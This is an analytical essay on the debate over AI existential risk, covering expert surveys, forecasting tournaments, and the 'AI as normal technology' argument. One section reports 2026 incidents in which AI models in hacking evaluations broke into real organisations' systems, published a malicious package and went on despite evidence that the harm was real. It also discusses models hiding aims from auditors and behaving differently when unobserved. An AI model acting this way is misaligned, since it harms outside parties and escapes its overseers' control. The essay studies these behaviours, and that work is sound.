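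AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, along with the claims that AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough. Scott Alexander, who wrote for the project, argued that there is no reason to think evolution made people the best possible forecasters. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that their claim was never about unaided people. They argue that human ability comes from tools, so better AI makes people more capable too.

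This answers Alexander's point about evolution but not the worry behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess a person with a computer can hardly do better than play whatever the computer recommends. They attribute this to the computer's speed and think few other tasks are like chess. If running a company or a power grid became like chess, the people in charge would still have an AI, but they would have nothing to add to its advice and no good way to tell when it was bad.

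The guide goes further on safety, saying that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". It argues that the limits on AI's power lie mostly outside the system, so a system could not overcome them by improving its own design. This holds for a bank's rule that two people must approve a large payment, but less so if the system can persuade both people or break into the bank's computers.

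The journalist Derek Thompson accepted most of Kapoor and Narayanan's economics but not their view of the risks. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asked whether AI was normal at all. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, conceding that an attacker can do harm with AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. They propose strengthening the targets, as people did when computer worms first spread across the internet, because they think limits on who may have powerful AI would gain only a few months.

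They were discussing human attackers, but the concession also matters for loss of control, because an AI that escaped its operators' control would not have to wait for adoption either. Slow adoption protects people from systems that need permission to act, but the critics are worried about systems that act without it.

### When a failure is final

After the Comet airliner crashes killed everyone on board, investigators were still alive to study the failure, the wreckage stayed where it fell, and the fuselage they tested in a water tank did not hold up better because they were watching. Trial and correction depends on all three conditions, and critics of the engineering view say that none of them would hold for a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

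They argue that developers can learn from an AI system's failures while it is too weak to stop people from correcting it, but that once it is strong enough to stop them, a serious failure can leave them unable to fix it. In their view, developers will have a theory of how the system will behave at that point, based on weaker systems and simulations, but the theory will get its first real test when the system first has a real chance to take over. Soares points out that even Newton's mechanics, after extensive successful testing, gave wrong answers at very high energies. Physicists survived those errors, so they could correct the theory.

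The argument does not require every failure to be final. Suppose that developers would need to learn from 20 serious failures before they could handle a superintelligence, and that people would have a 10 per cent chance of not recovering from each one. The chance of getting through all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If the risk is only 1 per cent per failure, the chance of getting through all 20 is about 82 per cent. And if developers have learned enough from weaker systems to need only two more failures, their chance is 81 per cent even with a 10 per cent risk each time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why engineers might reasonably hope to succeed, either by keeping failures small or by learning most of the lessons early.

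Engineers sometimes succeed without a second chance. The James Webb Space Telescope, launched in 2021, went too far away for anyone to repair it. It worked, even though the failure of any one of more than 300 parts could have ended the mission. But the first Ariane 5, the type of rocket that later carried the telescope, veered off course and broke up within a minute of launch in 1996. Its engineers had reused guidance software from the smaller Ariane 4. The software had worked well on that rocket, but the Ariane 5's greater sideways speed produced a number too large for it to handle.

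A method that works on a weaker machine can fail on a stronger one for reasons that seem obvious afterwards. The builders of the Webb telescope avoided this partly by testing it in cold and vacuum much like those in space. AI developers can do the same only if a system behaves in tests as it would when the stakes are real, and an AI, unlike a telescope, may be able to distinguish tests from real use.

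Pope and Belrose would say that this exaggerates the leap, because developers can check each generation with the help of the one before. Belrose finds a sudden jump to overwhelming ability very implausible. But gradual progress can still lead to a sudden loss of control. If a prisoner digs an inch of tunnel a night, the guards may notice nothing until he is gone, unless they search his cell. Gradual progress gives developers more chances to catch a problem, but this helps only if they know what to look for.

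### The incidents of 2026

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) disclosed that Anthropic's Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The company found a fourth case in August, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines what went wrong. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information by hacking into a target machine. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

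In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library where most programmers get Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that it was in a simulation. Researchers reran the episode from various points with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model admitted that real harm was more likely but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

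Anthropic first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. It now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them finish the task. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done and no goal beyond the one they had been given. The finding about concealment is slightly weakened because Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

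An engineer can find much encouragement here. The harm was limited, investigators worked out much of what had happened, and a properly sealed test environment would have prevented all four incidents. Later models also did better. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test not used in the training.

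A critic can cite the same document. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults in earlier models, but its pre-release checks did not show how serious they had become. Its search of about 141,000 test records missed the fourth incident. Thirty per cent is also a high rate for a severely harmful action, even if the newer models took such actions only after saying, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

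The incidents are especially awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor. They write in their guide that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, but these models reached outside systems before anyone had decided to trust them with that access. Other developers had similar trouble. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face and built their own message board, and that British government testers recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that connecting a hacking agent to the internet is a kind of deployment, and that limiting its access, as they recommend, would have prevented the harm. But then the safeguards have to start in the laboratory, and slow adoption by hospitals and factories does not provide them.

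The best evidence for the engineering view comes from ordinary use. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model on people's judgements of which answers were better. People preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Companies have used such training ever since, and hundreds of millions of people now rely on chatbots that mostly do as they are asked. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that alignment can stop determined misuse, credit it with making these products possible. This shows that developers can shape a model's behaviour in situations like those it was trained on, when people can judge the results. It is weaker evidence of how a model would behave if it could gain something by deceiving those people.

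*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that the most advanced models had proved "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control" in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Models have also become harder to monitor because they show less of their reasoning. The sources were anonymous and the article gives no test results, so outsiders cannot tell how bad the failures were. Worried employees may also be more likely than others to talk to a reporter. Still, disagreement among the engineers is hard to reconcile with the idea that control is routine.

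The companies have shown that they will sometimes slow down. OpenAI delayed its Astra model over possible cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and has since released it. Anthropic told Mills that it might hold back "even when it costs us". An aircraft maker also delays a faulty design, but it has a regulator that can ground the aeroplane.

### Whether lessons carry over to stronger systems

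Both sides agree that developers can correct the systems they have now, at least in part. They disagree about whether what developers learn from those systems will still apply to much stronger ones. Pope and Belrose think it will, because the same training methods will shape each generation. Soares thinks it will not, because a system that could defeat its makers is in a situation no weaker system has faced.

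Researchers can test part of this. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on language tasks using the answers, mistakes included, of a far weaker model about as capable as GPT-2. With an improved training method, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5. It had learned the intended tasks without copying all of the weaker model's errors, which is what people would need from a system smarter than they are. But GPT-4 had no incentive to mislead the weaker model, and it still did worse than it does when trained on correct answers.

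Developers could test this better by writing down, before training a much more capable model, which of their earlier corrections will hold and how often the new model will misbehave. They would then check these predictions in situations the model believes are real and in which it would benefit from disobeying. If the predictions came true over several large jumps in ability, critics would have good reason to lower their estimate of the danger. If corrections that worked on one generation kept failing on the next, the comparison with aircraft would look much weaker. Mythos 5 is some evidence against the engineers' view, since known faults became more severe without the tests showing it. The improvement in its successors supports their view, provided it lasts in much stronger models.

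Concealment would matter more than recklessness. Developers can correct a reckless model because its recklessness is visible, as it was with the Claude models. A model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test, and tried to keep its aims through retraining, would damage the process of correction itself. If it hid its aims perfectly, its test results would be the same as those of a model with nothing to hide.

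Developers can reduce this difficulty by planting a hidden aim in a model and testing whether colleagues who don't know the aim can find it. When Anthropic tried this in 2025, three of four teams succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's internal workings and training data. That supports the view that access makes AI easier to control than people are. Hubinger, who leads such tests at Anthropic, was less confident by September 2026. Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations* (2026) quotes him as writing that auditing models for alignment "is starting to get really hard" and that researchers will need new techniques to keep up. As long as teams can find planted aims in more capable models, an audit that finds nothing is some evidence that a model has no hidden aim. Without that ability, developers won't know whether their corrections have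 worked.

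## What surveys and structured debates show about who holds the objections

Most of the people quoted so far are well known for their views on AI risk, so their disagreements don't show how common each objection is among AI researchers. In February and March 2022, the researcher Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 at random from submissions to two leading machine learning conferences and found the other five through recommendations.

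In 40-to-60-minute conversations, Gates presented some arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous and asked for the researchers' reactions. Gates and Maheen Shermohammed then tagged and counted the common responses for *Quantitative analysis of interviews*. Three quarters of the researchers said at some point that people would eventually build something like AGI, but they disagreed about whether the arguments for danger were valid. Random selection makes this sample better than most, though researchers who agree to a long conversation about AI risk may not be typical.

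### Field's survey of 111 experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used a language model to extract the main objections and counterarguments from 42 of Gates's interviews, then turned the top nine into questionnaire statements that people could agree or disagree with. Some statements favour worrying about AI and others oppose it.

Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people and got 111 responses (about 10 per cent). Most of the people contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students and 20 LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. The questionnaire defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which is closer to superintelligence than the definition used here.

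The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement, followed by each group's average on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
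| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
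| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |

Each of the first four statements had the support of a large minority. People who agree with them do not necessarily dismiss the danger. Since 43 per cent thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77 per cent thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20 per cent must have thought both.

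In this sample, safety researchers and academics were far apart on whether people could turn off an advanced AI, with averages of 1.29 and 2.93, but fairly close on whether advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation.

These comparisons depend on very few people. The averages for safety researchers are all consistent with a group of seven, and the averages for industry are consistent with a group of 14. If one of the seven had strongly agreed, rather than strongly disagreed, that we can always turn AIs off, the group's average would have been 1.86 instead of 1.29.

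Field found that people who expected AIs to be tools were more likely to say that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always turn AIs off. People who expected AIs to have a drive for self-preservation were more likely to say that researchers should be concerned. Field calls the first outlook "AI as controllable tool" and the second "AI as uncontrollable agent". Views on when to build AGI fitted the same pattern. Respondents who wanted it soon averaged 3.4 on the statement that we could always turn AIs off, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8.

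Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25. At that level, one answer accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other, so it doesn't follow that experts fall into two camps with few people in between. It is still interesting that the beliefs are linked at all, because the objections deny different premises. A person could, without contradiction, expect AIs to have goals of their own and also expect to be able to switch them off.

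### Familiarity and persuasion

Field also asked how well respondents knew some AI safety terms, including "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew this term well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Of those familiar with "instrumental convergence", 29 per cent thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41 per cent of the others. But only 23 per cent of respondents were familiar with scalable oversight, so the 15 per cent is probably three or four people.

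The survey's abstract mistakenly gives the share of experts who had heard of instrumental convergence as only 21 per cent, which makes them look less informed than they were. That figure is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. Another 63 per cent had either never heard of it or only heard of it. At least 37 per cent had therefore heard of it, and the true figure is higher if any of the 63 per cent had.

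The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was weak (−0.23), although Field concludes that unfamiliarity "strongly correlated" with lower concern. Reading about AI safety may make people more worried, but worried people may also read more about it, and safety researchers are likely to be both worried and well read because of their jobs. The questions also tested vocabulary more than understanding. Half the respondents expected AIs to develop drives for self-preservation, although most knew little or nothing about the term "instrumental convergence", the theory that predicts those drives. Safety researchers knew less than the others about some standard machine learning concepts.

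To test whether arguments change minds, Field had each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random, and then rate the statements again. Three were warnings by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI misuse that did not mention AGI or extinction. Respondents found Russell's passage the most convincing, but no passage produced a clear change in opinion. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. Field did not check whether views changed later.

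A live event at Harvard in March 2026 had a clearer effect. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who came to hear Soares talk about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and Kestin then raised counterarguments in a longer conversation. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 29 raised their estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, 6 lowered it and 54 left it unchanged. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

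Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Before the talk, however, estimates did not differ significantly between people who knew more about the arguments and people who knew less, which does not fit the pattern in Field's survey.

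The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so it was hardly typical. The speaker was one of the study's two authors. Attendees answered the second survey right after the event, when they may have felt some pressure to agree with him, and nobody surveyed them again months later.

### Four months of argument, then eight weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute gave people much longer to persuade each other in a 2022 tournament. The participants were 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 80 experts on various threats to humanity. Rose Hadshar and the institute report that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, against 0.38 per cent for the median superforecaster. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period,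 the figures were 12 and 2.13 per cent. A forecaster who expected people to lose control but survive could still give low answers to both questions.

Teams of forecasters included several familiar objections in their written arguments. Some said that AI systems would have no ill intent, that people would defend themselves or that nobody would put AI in charge of critical systems. Others thought advanced AI would not arrive in time. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent when they assumed that AGI would exist by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2 to 6 per cent. Doubts about timing therefore partly explain the superforecasters' low estimates, but the superforecasters remained much less worried than the experts even when they assumed AGI would exist.

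Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side "materially moved" the other in four months, even though the institute paid participants for persuasive arguments. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to support what they already believed, especially about events too distant for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried others were.

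The format may also be part of the reason. In comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants complained about slow written exchanges, and one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts were also unusual in that about 42 per cent had attended a meeting of effective altruists, whose movement has long taken AI risk seriously, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

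In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk, as described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. Both groups read, wrote and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

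The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 per cent at the start to 0.12 per cent at the end. The concerned participants' median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants said something other than the arguments had changed their forecasts.

According to the institute, both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. However, one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's main point, that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely.

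Both groups expected powerful AI, but they disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88 per cent. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

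The two groups also wanted different evidence. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous abilities, such as an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research. But the institute estimated that answering one of the best questions the groups found would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between them.

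This is a poor result for eight weeks' work, but scientists who collaborate with their rivals often keep their views too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of participants reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24 per cent reported no change and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in September 2025, covers the 38 short-term questions from the tournament that had answers by then. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, experts had given an average probability of 24.6 per cent to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. But across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and people with better short-term forecasts did not have consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The results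 therefore count against the superforecasters' expectations of slow AI progress, but they don't show which group is right about extinction.

### Newer surveys

The best-known surveys of AI researchers also ask for probabilities. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave much higher numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed a doomer's point of view.

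When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by about six orders of magnitude. Nobody has shown that question wording sways experts as much, but the result is a reason not to take small differences between surveys seriously.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 researchers in mid-2024, asking what one thing worried them most about AI instead of asking for probabilities. Malicious use was named by 11 per cent, hype by 5 per cent, alignment or control by 4 per cent, and existential risk by only 3 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as normal technology.

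The answers don't fully support that conclusion. The survey shows that few researchers put loss of control first, but someone who worries most about criminals using AI may also think a superintelligence would be impossible to control. In Field's survey, most respondents thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and both findings could be true of the same people.

Newer forecasts bear more directly on the objection that AGI is too far away. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100. The median arrival year, assuming AGI does arrive, was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform most professionals at non-physical work at a reasonable cost. Since 2025, superforecasters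 had also raised their expectations of AI's effect on society more than experts had. As with Ng's comparison to Mars, whether 2050 is too far away to worry about depends on how long people need to prepare.

In May and June 2026, the same panel answered questions about harm from AI for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). If AI progresses slowly until 2030, the median expert sees a 2 per cent chance that by 2100 it will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. If AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work by 2030, the median estimate rises to 10 per cent.

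Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, while experts gave 62 per cent. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, neither of which requires an AI that seeks power or resists being switched off.

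## Why the objections keep returning

In 2023, two groups of forecasters debated AI risk for eight weeks. They learned to summarise each other's arguments but still disagreed almost as much as when they started. In the wider debate, the same objections return with every new book and AI model. Participants explain this in three ways.

Many people who worry about AI say that their critics have not read the replies to their objections. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) complains that many commentators seem "completely unaware" of the literature, and that anyone who has seen *Terminator* feels qualified to comment. He recommends education, because he thinks it is "difficult for a sharp mind" to study the best work and remain unconvinced.

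Some critics answer that they have read the replies and found them unconvincing. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a careful version of this answer in the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). The classic arguments convinced him at first, but he came to think that they relied on vague concepts and toy thought experiments. He had more sympathy for some newer arguments, but these amounted to a few blog posts. He was uncomfortable that people were giving away millions of dollars and changing careers on that basis.

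Others blame the way people conduct the debate. Newcomers join without having heard the objections or the replies, much of the literature is in forum threads, and there is no statement of the case that everyone accepts. Some people also benefit from raising alarm or dismissing it, regardless of whether the arguments are sound.

These explanations predict different things. If ignorance is the cause, people who read the replies should drop their objections. If the replies are weak, the objections that return should be the ones nobody has answered well. If the cause is how people conduct the debate, even objections that somebody has settled should return.

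### The lists of objections

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing answered nine objections, including the claims that thinking belongs to an immortal soul, that a machine could never enjoy strawberries and cream, and that people may have telepathy. All nine are reasons to doubt that machines could think, rather than reasons to expect a thinking machine to be safe. The objection closest to today's debate is that thinking machines would have such dreadful consequences that we should hope they are impossible. Turing thought that people who felt this way needed consolation more than an argument.

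Ten years later Paul Armer, of the RAND Corporation, surveyed attitudes towards intelligent machines. He wanted people who denied that machines could be intelligent to tolerate research on the question, though he did not expect to change their minds. Armer was defending AI research from its critics, whereas later lists of objections were mostly compiled to defend concern about where that research would lead.

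In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed proposals for reducing the danger, writing for both newcomers and veterans of the field. They named regulation, confining an AGI, and merging people with machines among the most promising proposals for the medium term. Six years later, in his list of objections, Yampolskiy cited Stuart Russell's examples of flawed suggestions, which include merging with the machines and "Can't we just put it in a box?" Both judgements can be right, because a box might buy time without solving the problem permanently. But a newcomer who proposes one may hear that the idea is promising or that it is a beginner's mistake, depending on which survey the other person has read.

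Yampolskiy's 2021 list names 35 objections in six groups and mentions about two dozen more for later work. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a longer survey with the same main title as the 2021 paper, sorts objections by the type of mistaken thinking behind them, under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion", so it has no category for correct objections.

MIRI compiled online answers to common questions about each chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. The supplement's *Resources for Chapter 1* and *Resources for Chapter 5* also list questions that the book itself covers. Several of these questions match older entries.

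| Objection | Turing, 1950 | Yampolskiy, 2021 | The 2025 book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines cannot surpass people | Most of the nine deny that machines can even equal people | "Superintelligence is Impossible" | Can machines really become smarter than humans? |
| A machine would have no motive to harm us | Not listed | Drives for self-preservation and control "have to be programmed in" | What motive would AI have for wiping us out? |
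| A very intelligent machine would be good | Not listed | "Superintelligence is Benevolence" | Won't AIs discover that they should help us flourish? |
| Something better should replace us | Not listed | "Let the Smarter Beings Win" | Would that be a meaningful end to humanity? |
| A superintelligence would trade with us or leave us alone | Not listed | No separate entry | Won't we be valuable as trading partners? Why wouldn't it leave? |

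The objections have changed more than the complaint about repetition suggests. Turing's opponents denied that machines could think, while most later objectors grant that a machine might think but ask why it would be dangerous. New arguments also keep appearing. Yampolskiy's list does not include Pope and Belrose's argument that developers can adjust a network more precisely than parents can shape a child, or Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that institutions will adopt AI slowly, both of which appeared after 2021.

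The "mathematical objection", one of nine that Turing answered in 1950, used the limits that Gödel and Turing himself had found in formal systems to argue that no machine could equal a human mind. Turing replied that nobody had shown that human minds were free of such limits. Alfonseca and colleagues now use the same family of results to argue that people could never contain a machine. The reply that engineers need to check only their own program does not apply to the 1950 objection, which was not about checking programs.

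Other entries have persisted despite a good answer. Yampolskiy quotes a 2017 paper in which Adriana Braga and Robert Logan say that only humans can have imagination, intuition and many other qualities. Some of these qualities, such as emotions, partly involve inner experience, and no proof or game will show whether a machine has them. But if "imagination" means producing things the programmers would not have thought of, Good's triangle had settled the question 55 years earlier. Weak replies therefore cannot fully explain why the objections keep returning.

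### Critics who already knew the replies

Ignorance cannot explain the dispute of 1960, because Samuel was answering an article that began by rejecting his objection.

It does not explain Newport's position either. Newport links to Good's 1965 paper and calls the idea that AI will build better AI a "warmed-over version" of a trope that futurists have peddled since the 1960s. He counts the argument's age against it. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century was wrong, and age does count against a forecast, but it doesn't count against a claim about what such a machine could do if somebody built it. If age discredited arguments, it would discredit Lovelace's remark more than Good's argument, because her remark is 122 years older.

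Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* also observes that runaway machines are a persistent trope of science fiction. Familiarity may explain why people find the plot easy to believe, but it is not evidence that the plot is false. The subtitle says that "You can't ban something that doesn't exist", but many countries have banned human cloning even though, as far as anyone knows, nobody has done it.

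Yampolskiy's list contains a counterexample to his diagnosis. He quotes LeCun as saying that evolution gave people their drives for resources and influence, and comments that this "dismisses research" in which such drives also appear in AI. But LeCun discusses the coffee robot in the same passage and rejects the argument because, as he also told Bengio in 2019, designers would have to be stupid to leave out the safeguards. That may be a bad reason, but anyone who thinks so has to explain why the safeguards would fail, and telling LeCun to read Omohundro doesn't do that.

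Ignorance still accounts for some of the repetition. Most of the experts in Field's survey knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, and newcomers at Soares's Harvard talk changed their estimates most. Lempel and colleagues, introducing a critic, say very few sceptical experts had gone through the classic arguments and written down point by point where they disagreed.

People who worry about AI have also overlooked their own literature. A contributor to an online forum on AI risk read Wiener's 1960 article and was struck by how closely it matched the forum's own discussions. For example, Wiener had used the monkey's paw to make the same point as a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky about a device that grants wishes literally. In the essay, a man wishes his mother out of a burning building, and an explosion hurls her body clear. Readers who knew Wiener's article could have looked up Samuel's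 answer to it and asked whether their own arguments held up any better than Wiener's.

### Replies that do not meet the objection

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, has objected that doomsday scenarios involve a long series of steps, "a failure of which at any point would negate the apocalypse". Yampolskiy's 2021 survey quotes this as an example of how professional sceptics are disposed to question everything. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy do reply that the argument is incorrect because AI is already harmful. But Shermer was talking about an apocalypse, and harm on today's scale is compatible with his argument. A better reply is that the steps are not independent, since a system clever enough for one is more likely to manage the next. Another is that people might lose control by a route that skips some of the steps. Someone who has read only the published replies has good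 reason to repeat the objection.

The 2021 reply to the off-switch objection is hardly better. Yampolskiy says that computer viruses are a very weak kind of malevolent AI, so it should be obvious why turning an AI off may not be practical. Viruses are hard to turn off because they spread to computers whose owners do not know about them. The comparison applies to an AI that has copied itself across the internet, but not to one that runs only in its developer's data centre, which is what most people who mention the switch have in mind.

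The objection about random goals, by contrast, has become stronger over time. In 2013 the blogger Alexander Kruel argued that an AI comes out of research and competition in which products that do what people mean survive, so it is not a random pick from all possible minds. Yampolskiy answered that being better than other products does not mean being good, as most existing software shows. In 2020 Garfinkel gave a version of the objection that this answer does not address. Most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open. If the aeroplane has 100 windows, there are about 10³⁰ combinations of open and closed ones, and only one has them all closed, yet that is how airliners fly. Counting designs therefore predicts very little unless we know how the designers choose among them.

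Thorstad's example of the old lady crossing the street applies the idea behind Kruel's 2013 objection to a later theorem by Turner and colleagues. A reply to Thorstad that points to bad software therefore addresses only the 2013 objection.

When a reply to one objection works, a critic may accept it and raise another, as Garfinkel does. People sometimes say that a superintelligence would be too clever to do anything as stupid as turning everyone into paperclips. Garfinkel rejects this because he accepts the orthogonality thesis, but he objects to the classic picture, in which developers make systems steadily cleverer and have to find the right goals before a deadline. He thinks that goals and abilities usually develop together. For example, the metal strip in a thermostat bends as it warms and cuts the current, which makes the device act as though it wanted a steady temperature and also makes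 it able to keep one. Likewise, developers can't build a robot that cleans houses as well as a person does without getting across what people want from a cleaner, so they would have to make progress on the robot's goals to make it useful.

This refined objection deserves a new reply. The coin experiment, published two years later, supplies part of one because it showed that a system can remain capable in new situations without pursuing the intended goal. However, the failure was easy to see, so the experiment does not refute Garfinkel's expectation that developers would see small failures before large ones.

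### A case that has changed

A critic also has to know which argument to answer. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) compared Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with later arguments. Bostrom's case relied on a sudden jump in one AI system's abilities. The jump explained how that system could get far ahead of the others and why developers could not solve alignment by trial and error. It also explained how a system could turn treacherous without warning, because if abilities grew gradually, people would presumably have caught weaker systems making clumsy attempts at deception.

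Later writers dropped the assumption that AI capability would jump suddenly. The researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace argued that even if AI improves gradually, human values could fade in importance once badly aligned systems operate throughout the economy. Others worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people value. Adamczewski found that these arguments were generally less detailed than the earlier ones.

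To a critic, this may look like changing the premises to keep the same conclusion. Someone who spent a year refuting the sudden jump could reasonably feel cheated on hearing that the argument no longer needs it. Garfinkel put the chance of a very large jump below 10 per cent. As far as he remembered, *Superintelligence* never directly argues that a jump is more plausible than smooth progress, and he had picked up most of the reasons for expecting one from conversations and scattered remarks. He had written up his own criticisms, but few people had sent him counterarguments. One complaint he received was that he gave too little weight to arguments merely because nobody had written them up properly.

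The shift after 2014 was largely one of emphasis, though. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, written before Bostrom's book came out, describes two routes to catastrophe. In one, AGIs rapidly become far more intelligent or numerous. In the other, people hand over more and more decisions to AGIs until people can hardly replace them, even if the AGIs no longer obey. The second route is essentially the one in Butler's treatise of 1872, so the gradual argument is much older than Bostrom's.

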